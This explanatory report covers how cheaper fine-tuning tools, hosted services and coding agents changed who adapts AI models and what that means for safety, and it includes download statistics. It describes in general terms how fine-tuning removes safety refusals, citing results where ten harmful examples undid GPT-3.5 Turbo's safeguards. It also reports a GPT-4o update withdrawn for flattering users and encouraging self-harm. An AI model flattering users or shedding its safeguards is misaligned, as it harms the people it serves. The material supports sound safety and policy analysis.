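# How wider access to fine-tuning affects the safety of adapted AI models

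## What fine-tuning is and why access to it matters

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data to change how it behaves. A law firm may fine-tune a language model to draft in its house style, a hospital to handle clinical text, and a hobbyist to remove the refusals its developer built in. Fine-tuning once required specialists and expensive hardware, but free tools, tutorials and rented services have made it possible for people who have neither. Researchers and companies disagree about whether this wider access makes AI safer or more dangerous.

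### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are typically billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a developer runs the model over trillions of words and word-pieces, repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to what actually came next. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

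After pretraining, a model only continues text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions, and they add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes two precautions OpenAI took with gpt-oss, a pair of models released in August 2025. The company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining data, and later trained the models to refuse certain unsafe requests. Filtering is meant to keep knowledge out of a model, while safety training leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model responds, so removing the refusals does not require adding biological data back.

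Fine-tuning repeats the basic operation of pretraining with far fewer and more pointed examples. Suppose that a clinic wants a model to turn its doctors' clipped visit notes into letters that patients can read. Staff gather a few hundred old notes, each with the letter that a doctor wrote from it. The training program feeds in a note, computes how probable the model finds the doctor's letter, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that letter more probable. If x is a note, y its letter and θ the parameters, the program tries to minimise the loss

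L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x),

summed over all the pairs. It does so in many small steps, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Nobody writes a rule about letters into the model. The numbers move, and new notes start to produce letters in the clinic's manner. The data requirement is modest: OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements from 50 to 100.

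The clinic's new model is a derivative model, and the one it started from is the base model. Some techniques use fewer computing resources by training a small add-on file (a LoRA adapter) or storing the parameters with fewer bits (quantization), but the training objective stays the same. That objective doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests, which is one reason an innocent job like the clinic's can accidentally weaken safety training.

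### Downloaded weights and hosted jobs

The clinic could do this work in two ways. It could take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, and train it on its own computer. The patients' notes would then never leave the building. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, listed this kind of confidentiality among the benefits of open weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that open-weight is a looser term than open-source, because a developer can publish the parameters and keep the training data and history to itself. Alternatively, the clinic could use hosted fine-tuning. It would upload its examples to a company, which would train the model on its own servers, and the clinic would send its notes to those servers to use the result.

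A host can inspect a fine-tuning job at every stage. Microsoft screens the training data and fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, then evaluates the finished model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories, from hate speech to instructions for self-harm, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. A host can also end the service altogether. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Its customers' fine-tuned models last only as long as their base models, so a clinic that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its letters would lose that model on 14 January.

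Once the weights are released, the original developer can neither see nor stop any of this. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At release, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could remove the models' refusals by fine-tuning and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Filters that check a model's inputs and outputs are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them off.

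The developer's remaining control comes from its choices before release and its legal terms. For instance, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds anyone who uses the company's weights "and any modified version". The company can enforce such terms only against people it can find.

The two routes also overlap. VentureBeat reported that Thinking Machines runs a service called Tinker, on which customers fine-tune open-weight models using the company's machines. The host that could inspect a fine-tuning job therefore may not be the developer that did the safety training. The company offers its own model, Inkling, both for download and on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), so a customer whom Tinker turned away could download the weights instead.

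Hosting does not guarantee that anyone catches harmful fine-tuning. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service bypassed many of its safeguards for under $0.20. The researchers concluded that hosted fine-tuning brings the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the same result to argue that restricting the release of weights does not fix the underlying weakness. The paper is right about the weakness but overlooks the host's ability to respond. A host that discovers the attack can change its checks, close the account and withdraw the model, whereas a developer can do none of this for copies that others have already downloaded.

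### The case that easier access raises hazard

In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) made an early argument that wider access to fine-tuning is dangerous, and much of the later dispute is about the steps in that argument. They knew that hosted fine-tuning was cheap and easier for beginners, but they concentrated on downloadable (open-weight) models because users can train these with any method and nobody can restrict the training.

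According to the paper, fine-tuning already needed orders of magnitude less computing, data and expertise than pretraining, and research was reducing these requirements further through more efficient algorithms, machine-written training data, LoRA and quantization. Other research let groups share the work by pooling computers in different places. In one experiment the paper cites, training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. Groups can also combine models they have trained separately. For example, one team can train a model for a language and another can train one for a task, and the combined model performs the task in that language.

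The next step is a definition. Risk, on the account that Chan and colleagues adopt, is the product of three factors:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hazard is how severe and how common the sources of harm are, exposure is how much people come into contact with them, and vulnerability is how badly people suffer when they do. The paper analyses only hazard and leaves the other two for later work. This limits its conclusion, because risk, the product of all three, can fall if better defences reduce vulnerability faster than hazard rises.

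To show that hazard rises, the paper considers small non-state groups that already want to carry out a chemical attack. Each group weighs the benefit of an attack against its cost. Cheap fine-tuning does not change the benefit, which comes from the group's motives, but it lowers the cost, because a model fine-tuned to coach the attackers can fill gaps in their knowledge. Even small gaps matter: the paper attributes failed attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to minor omissions of method. Cheaper fine-tuning therefore raises the net benefit of attacking for all such groups, and for some it rises from just below zero to above it. The number of groups that cross zero depends on how many were near it to begin with, which the paper does not estimate.

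Money is only one obstacle to harmful fine-tuning. Writing the training code should be a minor one, because tutorials and free software are plentiful. Removing a model's safeguards looked extremely cheap. The difficulty of adding a dangerous capability that the model lacks is harder to judge, since it depends on finding suitable data, and some practical know-how may never have been written down. A contrary view about biological weapons is that the main bottleneck is testing whether an agent spreads, which a language model does little to make easier.

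Cheap fine-tuning helps defenders too, so the argument depends on attackers gaining more. The defenders that Chan and colleagues consider are states, which deter attacks by identifying and punishing the culprits. They argue that identification fails mostly because there aren't sensors in the right places, that punishment fails because of jurisdictional problems, and that better models would ease neither difficulty. This is plausible for deterrence, which is only part of defence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper fine-tuning could also speed up the search for software flaws, so total damage might fall even if attacks increased, but they leave open whether it would.

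Oversight also becomes harder if many groups can pool resources, because more models will need testing for dangerous capabilities before release. The paper concedes that this would not increase the hazard if tests were reliable and affordable. But good testing requires outside experts and long periods of work, and it is hard to bill a loose collective for this when its members may be anonymous.

One objection is that pretraining gets cheaper every year, so attackers will eventually train their own models from scratch anyway. Chan and colleagues reply that this leaves time to prepare. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halves every nine months, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000, which leaves time to stockpile broad-spectrum antivirals or strengthen liability law. Open weights combined with cheap fine-tuning would remove that delay.

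The benefits they concede are substantial. Researchers outside the big companies need to fine-tune models to study them. Volunteers can adapt a model to a minority language that no large developer would serve. If only corporations and states can shape capable models, they gain power over public information that civil society cannot match.

The paper reports no experiment, count of people who fine-tune or estimate of attacks, and it describes the hazards as not yet having materialised. There is now some evidence on several of its premises. It described the models of 2023 as too weak to help with a chemical attack, and its argument concerned their successors. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The premise that safeguards can be removed has held up well. A team led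 by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tampered with all 21 popular open-weight models it tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

Small groups with cheap tools are less of a concern for the largest open-weight models, which still take resources and expertise to run and fine-tune. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore attributes the misuse risk from these models mainly to well-resourced actors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, so the concern is the highly motivated few. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested for this risk by fine-tuning the model for biological and cyber misuse. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the maliciously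 tuned version without any tuning. This suggests that the marginal risk, meaning the risk added beyond what people could already do, is small, though the tests did not measure how many people would attempt misuse.

### Participation, individual models and the ecosystem

Wider access raises three separate questions that people often confuse: who takes part in adapting models, how safe each adapted model is, and how safe the whole ecosystem of models, makers and users is. The answers can move in different directions. If a thousand clinics follow the one above, participation grows. Each clinic's model may refuse dangerous requests a little less reliably than its base model, which testers can check one model at a time. Whether the public is worse off depends on further facts, such as whether the clinics notice faults and share repairs, whether they all inherited the same flaw from the same base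 model, and whether anyone hostile can reach their systems. One person who posts a model stripped of its safeguards barely changes the number of participants or the average model's safety, but thousands of others can copy that model.

The industry dispute of July 2026 shows how easily questions about participation, individual models and the wider ecosystem get mixed together. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that dozens of companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), touches on all three questions. The signatories write that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models, which concerns participation.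 They acknowledge that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", which concerns individual models. They also say openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security" because many people can find and fix flaws, which concerns the ecosystem. Wider participation supports that last claim only if the newcomers do find flaws and the fixes reach the copies already in circulation.

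Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted the letter's points about access and competition but disagreed that they lead to safety. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might speed up the creation of a pandemic virus while defences would take years. He opposed a ban and wanted to settle the question through mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Both sides have products at stake, and neither the letter nor his reply includes measurements of the ecosystem. Counts of users and uploads can show who takes part, and refusal tests can show how a given derivative model behaves, but a claim about the ecosystem's safety needs records of attacks, harms and repairs.

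## How tools, tutorials and hosted services lowered the barrier

A few years ago, fine-tuning a large language model required four things most people lacked: expensive graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used for training), the money to run them, an engineer who could keep them working together, and a good set of training examples. All four have become easier to obtain. Hardware, money and skill are now rarely obstacles to adapting a small model, but a lack of good examples can still be a serious one, especially for someone who wants to teach a model an ability that no other model has.

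### Hardware

The main hardware problem was memory. Suppose that the clinic from the previous section wants to fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters, and that it adjusts all of them, which is called full fine-tuning. In a common set-up, the training program stores 2 bytes for each parameter's value, 2 for its gradient (the correction that the current examples call for), 4 for a more precise copy of the value, and 8 for two running averages that keep the steps steady. That comes to 16 bytes per parameter:

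8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 GB.

The intermediate results of each calculation need additional memory. Consumer graphics cards typically have 8 to 32 GB, so this work requires a data centre.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, removes most of the burden. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains a correction to it:

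W′ = W + BA.

If W has n rows and n columns, then B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The modifier chooses r, the rank, and usually keeps it small. Multiplying B by A produces a full n × n grid, so the correction can change every entry of W, but the program only has to learn the numbers in B and A. For a matrix with n = 4,096 and a rank of 16:

- W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters.
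- B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many.

The program needs gradients and running averages only for that 0.8%. If the same share held across the clinic's whole model, the LoRA adapter (all the Bs and As together) would have about 64 million parameters, and training it would take about 1 GB of memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, the finished adapter would be a file of roughly 130 MB, compared with 16 GB for the model it modifies, and would be easy to email or post online.

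This saving limits what an adapter can learn, because a rank-16 correction can change a matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation*, LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning on small datasets and much worse on very large ones. The company's rough rule is that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens (words or word-pieces) in the answers it learns from. If the clinic has 400 letters of 300 tokens each, the total is 120,000 tokens, and the adapter for a single matrix would be big enough. The ten harmful examples that undid many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards would also fit easily. LoRA therefore loses little performance on the small jobs that newcomers are most likely to run, whether harmless or harmful.

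With LoRA, the original weights are the largest item left in memory, and quantization shrinks them. A weight normally takes up 16 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the program has to round. In the simplest scheme, it divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own step size. If the step is 0.02, a weight of 0.053 becomes 0.06, and the program stores only the number of steps, 3. At half a byte each, 8 billion weights take up 4 GB. Training the rounded weights directly would work badly, because rounding would erase most of the small corrections. QLoRA combines quantization with LoRA and avoids this problem by keeping the 4-bit weights fixed and training a more precise adapter beside them.

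| Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Everything else stored for the trained parameters | 112 GB | about 1 GB | about 1 GB |
| Total before intermediate results | 128 GB | about 17 GB | about 5 GB |

Intermediate results and other overheads add to the memory QLoRA needs. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* says QLoRA needs 8 to 12 GB in practice for a 7-billion-parameter model and performs slightly worse than LoRA. A gaming PC can have that much memory.

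Fine-tuning is also within reach of people who own no suitable hardware. Google's Colab, a browser-based programming service, provides free use of a GPU with 16 GB of memory, and Hugging Face's *Examples* includes ready-made QLoRA notebooks for it. For training at home, Unsloth offers a free app that requires no programming and, according to Unsloth, cuts memory use by 70% without loss of accuracy. Some developers now compress their models before release. *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000* (Rogge, 2026) describes how Inkling 2 Mini, a model with about 26 billion parameters that came out in November 2026, ships in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit formats.

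### Money

Renting hardware for a job that needs so little memory is cheap. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) estimates that a full run on the company's GPUs costs $1 to $2 for a model with under 1 billion parameters, $5 to $15 for 1 to 3 billion, and $15 to $40 for 3 to 7 billion. The company advised against using that service for larger models.

A service such as Tinker makes the most difference for larger models. Thinking Machines launched it for selected users in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary laptop and sends requests to Tinker's servers. For the clinic, the first request would send a batch of notes and letters, and Tinker's GPUs would compute the gradient,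 the ∇L of the previous section. A second request would use that gradient to update the adapter. The program would repeat these two requests until the model's letters were good enough, and would send others to generate sample letters and save progress.

Thinking Machines manages the GPUs for Tinker's customers. Large models have to be spread over many GPUs, which SiliconANGLE says requires highly specialised skills. If a GPU fails during a job, Tinker moves the work to a healthy one and tries again, according to Thinking Machines' product page, *Tinker*. Customers can switch to a different model by changing one line of code.

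LoRA also helps explain the company's low prices. Because the original weights never change, one copy in memory can serve many customers at once, each with a small adapter. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* credits LoRA with making efficient use of GPU memory across parallel jobs. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists the November 2026 prices, some of which appear below. The last column assumes that the clinic's 400 pairs average 1,000 tokens each and that the program goes through them three times, for a total of 1.2 million tokens.

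| Model | Total parameters | Price per million training tokens | Clinic's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | $0.74 | $0.88 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | $1.50 | $1.80 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $5.61 | $6.73 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $38.40 |

Thinking Machines charges by the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so a larger model can cost less to train than a smaller one. All the models in the table except Qwen3-8B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Inkling 2 Small uses 17 billion, and training it costs less than half as much as training Qwen3.8-27B, a far smaller model that uses all its parameters for every token.

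These prices weaken the reassurance that only well-resourced groups can fine-tune the largest open-weight models. A small group can now adapt a model with 2.8 trillion parameters for less than the price of a textbook. Two obstacles remain. The training happens on a host's machines, where the host can inspect it. Customers can download their trained weights, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, but they then need somewhere to run the model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi-K3.1-Pro would fill 1,400 GB of memory, so someone who wanted to avoid hosts entirely would still need a small data centre. At the same precision, gpt-oss-120b would need about 60 GB, which fits on a single high-end workstation card.

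Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to keep lowering the barrier, because it gives away the weights of its first open-weight model, Inkling, and can then charge people to train them. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, points out that the company promoted the model as a good base for customisation rather than as the strongest available, and presented its availability on Tinker as one of the attractions.

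### Skill

Tinker's customers still need to know something about training, because they choose the data, the loss function and the tests. Thinking Machines warns that the service isn't a "magic black box" that makes fine-tuning easy. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs for a user, have since taken over much of the customers' work too.

In December 2025 Hugging Face released instructions and scripts that let an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code fine-tune a model from start to finish. The user names a model and a dataset in one sentence. The agent checks the data's format, picks a GPU, writes the training program and presents a plan. In the company's example, the plan for training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on programming problems calls for about 20 minutes of training at a cost of about $0.30. Once the user approves, the agent submits the job, reports on progress and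 suggests fixes if the job runs out of memory. For models above 3 billion parameters, it automatically uses LoRA. The finished model appears in the user's Hugging Face account.

The plan that the user approves covers the hardware, the running time, the cost and the new model's name, but not how the model will respond to dangerous requests.

Other companies soon offered something similar. Google published a sample prompt instructing an agent to rent a Colab GPU, install the software, fine-tune one of Google's small Gemma models with QLoRA and download the result. In June 2026 Sergio Paniego did this for free and without writing a training script, according to Plushcap's summary of *I fine-tuned a model for free from one prompt*, a Hugging Face blog post. By October users no longer needed their own coding agent. *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself* (Sharma and Abid, 2026)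 describes making six models by sending messages to ML Intern, an agent inside Hugging Face's chat website. ML Intern asks for a budget, runs a small trial, then trains, evaluates and publishes the model.

People can now complete a fine-tuning job without understanding it. Greyling, in *Agentic Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describes building a training pipeline with an agent's help and writes, "do I fully understand everything I did here…no". Greyling was still pleased to have got it working and learned something, which is reasonable for a personal project. But someone who starts training by typing one sentence may miss the chance to learn what can go wrong, which writing the training program by hand provided. Deliberate misuse is easier too, since one free tool removes a model's refusals with a single command.

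### Tutorials and the settings people copy

Tutorials made fine-tuning much easier to learn even before agents could do the work. Practitioners had learned much of the skill by trial and error and seldom wrote it down. A good tutorial turns that knowledge into steps a beginner can follow.

The learning rate, η in the previous section's formula, is a good example. LoRA needs a rate perhaps 20 to 100 times higher than full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines reports that people who convert an old program to LoRA often overlook this, get poor results and conclude that the method doesn't work. An experienced colleague would have spotted the mistake, but a beginner can avoid it by copying a line from the company's documentation, which supplies a function that calculates the multiplier (32 for one small Llama model and 128 for a large one). The rank is also set by default, to 32, unless the user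 changes it.

Fine-tuning tutorials are plentiful and often free. Carnes (2025), in *How to Fine-Tune Large Language Models*, announced a video course from freeCodeCamp, a free programming school, that runs from the basics to advanced applications. But readers who copy a tutorial's code also copy its old choices. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, lists tutorials by outside writers and warns that one of them relies on two outdated features. The library's developers noticed that problem and posted a correction. A missing safety test produces no error message, so readers who copy a program without such a test have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

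Agents copy from examples as well. The agent in Paniego's experiment read sample programs from the TRL library before writing its own, and Unsloth's *Deploying with Hugging Face Jobs* explains that the agent bases its training program on an example file in the Hugging Face package. What a few example files include or omit can therefore affect users who have never opened a tutorial.

Safety testing gets little attention in several official guides. Hugging Face's December 2025 tutorial covers setup, choosing a method, checking the data, monitoring training and compressing the result, but not testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Its monitoring advice is about the loss, which should fall steadily but could do so even as refusals disappeared. The evaluation page in Thinking Machines' late 2025 documentation for Tinker recommended testing the finished model, but the two standard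 tests in its example were IFEval, which measures instruction following, and MMLU, which measures general knowledge. The page linked to a longer list of tests. Google's guide for its Gemma models, *Full Model Fine-Tune using Hugging Face Transformers*, lists four goals, the last of which is to try out the model and do "vibe checks", an informal look at whether the answers seem right.

OpenAI ran its own safety tests, so its fine-tuning customers did not have to know about them. Nobody runs such tests for people who train open-weight models on their own machines, so the content of the guide matters more to them.

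The number of people whom tutorials and agents have brought into fine-tuning is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* page, where Claude Code users install the package, shows 34,575 installations. That indicates interest, but the package also handles datasets, evaluations and research papers, and installing it does not mean that someone trained a model. The count also does not separate newcomers from experienced engineers who wanted to save time. Measuring the effect of a tutorial would require comparing people who had it with similar people who did not.

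### Data

A modifier needs examples of the behaviour the model should learn, in a format the training program can read. Hugging Face calls dataset format the most common source of training failures. One method, which compares better and worse answers, requires them to be in columns named "chosen" and "rejected". Agents now check the format before the user spends any money and write the conversion code themselves. People without examples of their own can use a public dataset from Hugging Face, as in the $0.30 job.

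A larger change is that existing models can write the training examples. One of Sharma and Abid's projects started with the official model for turning short requests into detailed prompts for an image generator, which had 9 billion parameters and needed about 20 GB of memory. ML Intern had that model answer 8,797 sample requests, then trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to imitate the answers. The small model runs without a GPU and gives valid output 99.7% of the time. Computing for the whole project, including generating the examples, cost $16. This method requires a model that can already do the task, and a new model that only imitates it has no source of knowledge that the original lacks.

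Reinforcement learning relaxes the requirement in another way, because nobody has to write model answers. The modifier supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, the model tries each task several times, and the program adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Mercor, a company that builds such tasks, used Tinker to train Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 1,240 tasks from investment banking, law and consulting. On 480 tasks that the model had not seen, the number it solved at the first attempt rose from 55 to 110, by Mercor's own count. This was a gain in ability, not just a change of style. Scoring remains expensive, however, because Mercor relied on criteria written by experts in those professions.

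The cost of scoring also matters for misuse when someone wants to teach a model a dangerous skill, not just remove its refusals. In hacking, a program can often score an attack by checking whether it worked on a test computer. In biology, the equivalent check requires laboratory work, which neither LoRA nor a coding agent makes cheaper.

### Where access has narrowed

While open-weight models became easier to fine-tune, OpenAI was winding down its own fine-tuning service in stages. It first closed the service to new customers, then on 2 July 2026 to any organisation that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October as the removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are all due to be removed on the same day the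 following January. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January date, although its published minimum for generally available models is six months. A customer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the last day for new jobs could use the resulting model for eight days.

OpenAI's public notice gives no reason for ending the service and does not mention safety. Tessl, a software company, linked the decision to frontier models reducing the need for fine-tuning. That is plausible for many uses, since a capable model can often follow a written instruction that an older one had to learn from examples. But in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer said that instructions and reference documents had not been enough to give a fictional character a consistent personality. Another customer, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API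 and platform*, worried that money already spent on training would be wasted.

Some of them had a temporary alternative in Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Microsoft kept GPT-4o fine-tuning open to those who became customers by 31 March 2026, and it plans to keep the resulting models running until 31 March 2027.

Hosts of open-weight models retire them too. Thinking Machines removed all six of its Llama models from Tinker in June 2026. Customers who had downloaded their adapters could keep using them with a copy of Llama from elsewhere, whereas OpenAI's customers cannot download their fine-tuned models. Those who still need fine-tuning will have to start again, most likely with an open-weight model, and OpenAI's screening of finished models will not apply there.

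## Who adapts AI models now

Nobody keeps a register of the people who fine-tune AI models. A clinic that trains a model on its own computer leaves no public record, and a company such as OpenAI does not have to reveal how many customers have fine-tuned models on its servers. Most of what researchers know comes from Hugging Face's download logs. Individuals unaffiliated with a company or university account for a much larger share of those downloads than they did before 2023, but it is much less clear how many of them trained a model.

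### Five years of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of these logs, covering June 2020 to August 2025. The public site shows only the last 30 days of downloads for each model, but the team used internal records from Hugging Face, where four of the nine authors worked.

Raw counts would have misled them, because software fetches many models automatically. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads one small model during routine tests of its own code, although hardly anyone uses that model. The team filtered the data in several ways:

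- They counted at most one download of a model per user per day.
- They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads, and it left 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads.
- For their main rankings, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, since outdated software keeps fetching old ones.

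Annotators then recorded how developers had made the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, and the table gives shares of downloads within this group. Its last three rows describe the models and overlap with the rows above.

| Share of downloads | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
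| Unaffiliated individuals | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities and non-profits | 14.3% | 13.2% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| Image generators | 0.3% | 27.9% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Models made with LoRA or similar methods | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Quantized models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |

The individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. Nearly four-fifths of that gain had happened by 2023, and the share slipped slightly in 2025.

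The timing points to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in 2022. Hobbyists trained thousands of LoRA adapters for it, along with "textual inversions", small files that teach a model a new word for a style or an object. So the first big wave of amateur fine-tuning was for making images. Even in 2025, text generators accounted for only 20.3% of downloads. A slightly larger share went to models that classify text or turn it into numbers for a search engine, and these models don't refuse requests to begin with. The 39% is therefore a poor guide to how many people modify chatbots.

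The individuals' share is also concentrated in a few accounts. It was 38.7% over the whole five years, by coincidence the same as in 2025, and two accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, supplied 10 percentage points of it. Some of the most downloaded items may not be anyone's fine-tuning. One is called yolo-world-mirror, which suggests a copy of an existing model, and others have names like "misc" and "dependencies", which suggest folders of useful files.

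The share depends heavily on how downloads are counted. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported a ranking from the same project in which individuals had 13.9% of the downloads of popular new models. The ranking's figures imply about 6 billion downloads, nearly three times the study's five-year total, so it probably used the cruder public counts that feed the project's online dashboard.

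### People who repackage

In the year to August 2025, the most downloaded account for new models was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen with 4.6%. The account, which belongs to neither a large developer nor an individual, posts models in formats that suit LM Studio, an app for running them on a home computer. Two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, had 5.4% and 2.6%.

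Redistributors like these take a model someone else trained, compress it or convert it to another file format, and post the result. They don't need training examples or a view about how the model should behave. Compressing a model through quantization changes it, so redistributors who do this are modifiers in the broad sense, but their skills and intentions are very different from those of people who fine-tune.

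Since 2023, quantized models have gained share much faster than models made with LoRA and similar methods, as the table shows, and the trend seems to have continued. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes an August 2026 report by Hugging Face, gives figures for GGUF, a format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Repositories labelled as GGUF grew by 464% in seven months, while those labelled for Transformers, a standard library for training and running models, grew by 16%. Some of that difference may come from better labelling. People other than the original developers make nearly all of these conversions. Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models.

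*Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) argues that these intermediaries increasingly decide which models are practical for ordinary developers, and that one quantized release can affect adoption as much as a major base model. The download ranking supports the first claim better than the second. To run its model on a doctor's laptop, the clinic would probably start from a converted copy. But if lmstudio-community hadn't posted one, another account might well have done so within days, and the clinic would have ended up with the same model.

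### Many models, few of them used

Most posted models are rarely downloaded. Hugging Face's spring report on the platform (2026) stated that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads and that the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of downloads. The second claim looks like a mistake. In the study the report cites, by Longpre and colleagues, that share went to the 2,875 models that ever made a weekly top 200, which are still only 0.15% of the models on the site.

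The August report described an even more lopsided platform, in which 85.6% of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That leaves about 426,000 models with at least 200 downloads, but Longpre and colleagues had found 851,000 a year before. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless people deleted models on a vast scale, the two sources counted differently. Raw counts also include a lot of automated traffic. According to The AI Wire, one small model used for search had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, which is 70% of the filtered study's total for all models over five years.

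A measure that doesn't rely on download counts shows a similar pattern. Hugging Face lets people build public applications, called Spaces, that link to the models they use. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 57,414 of about 2.56 million models (2.24%) had a link to any Space, and that a tenth of those linked models had 79.8% of the links.

Participation can grow a great deal without spreading downloads more evenly. Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to study monopolies:

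HHI = Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the share of downloads that developer i receives. If ten developers each have a tenth, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and if one developer has everything, it is 1. A thousand newcomers whose models nobody downloads would leave it unchanged. The index fell sharply as image models spread and rose again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen gained ground. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeated the analysis, first counting only downloads of models under six months old and then counting models of any age, and the same fall and rise appeared both times.

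### The base models people choose

People who adapt models have also converged on a small number of base models, and their favourites change quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the derivatives labelled as based on one of them. It excluded conversions to GGUF and to a similar format for Apple computers, so its figures come closer than most to counting models that somebody trained.
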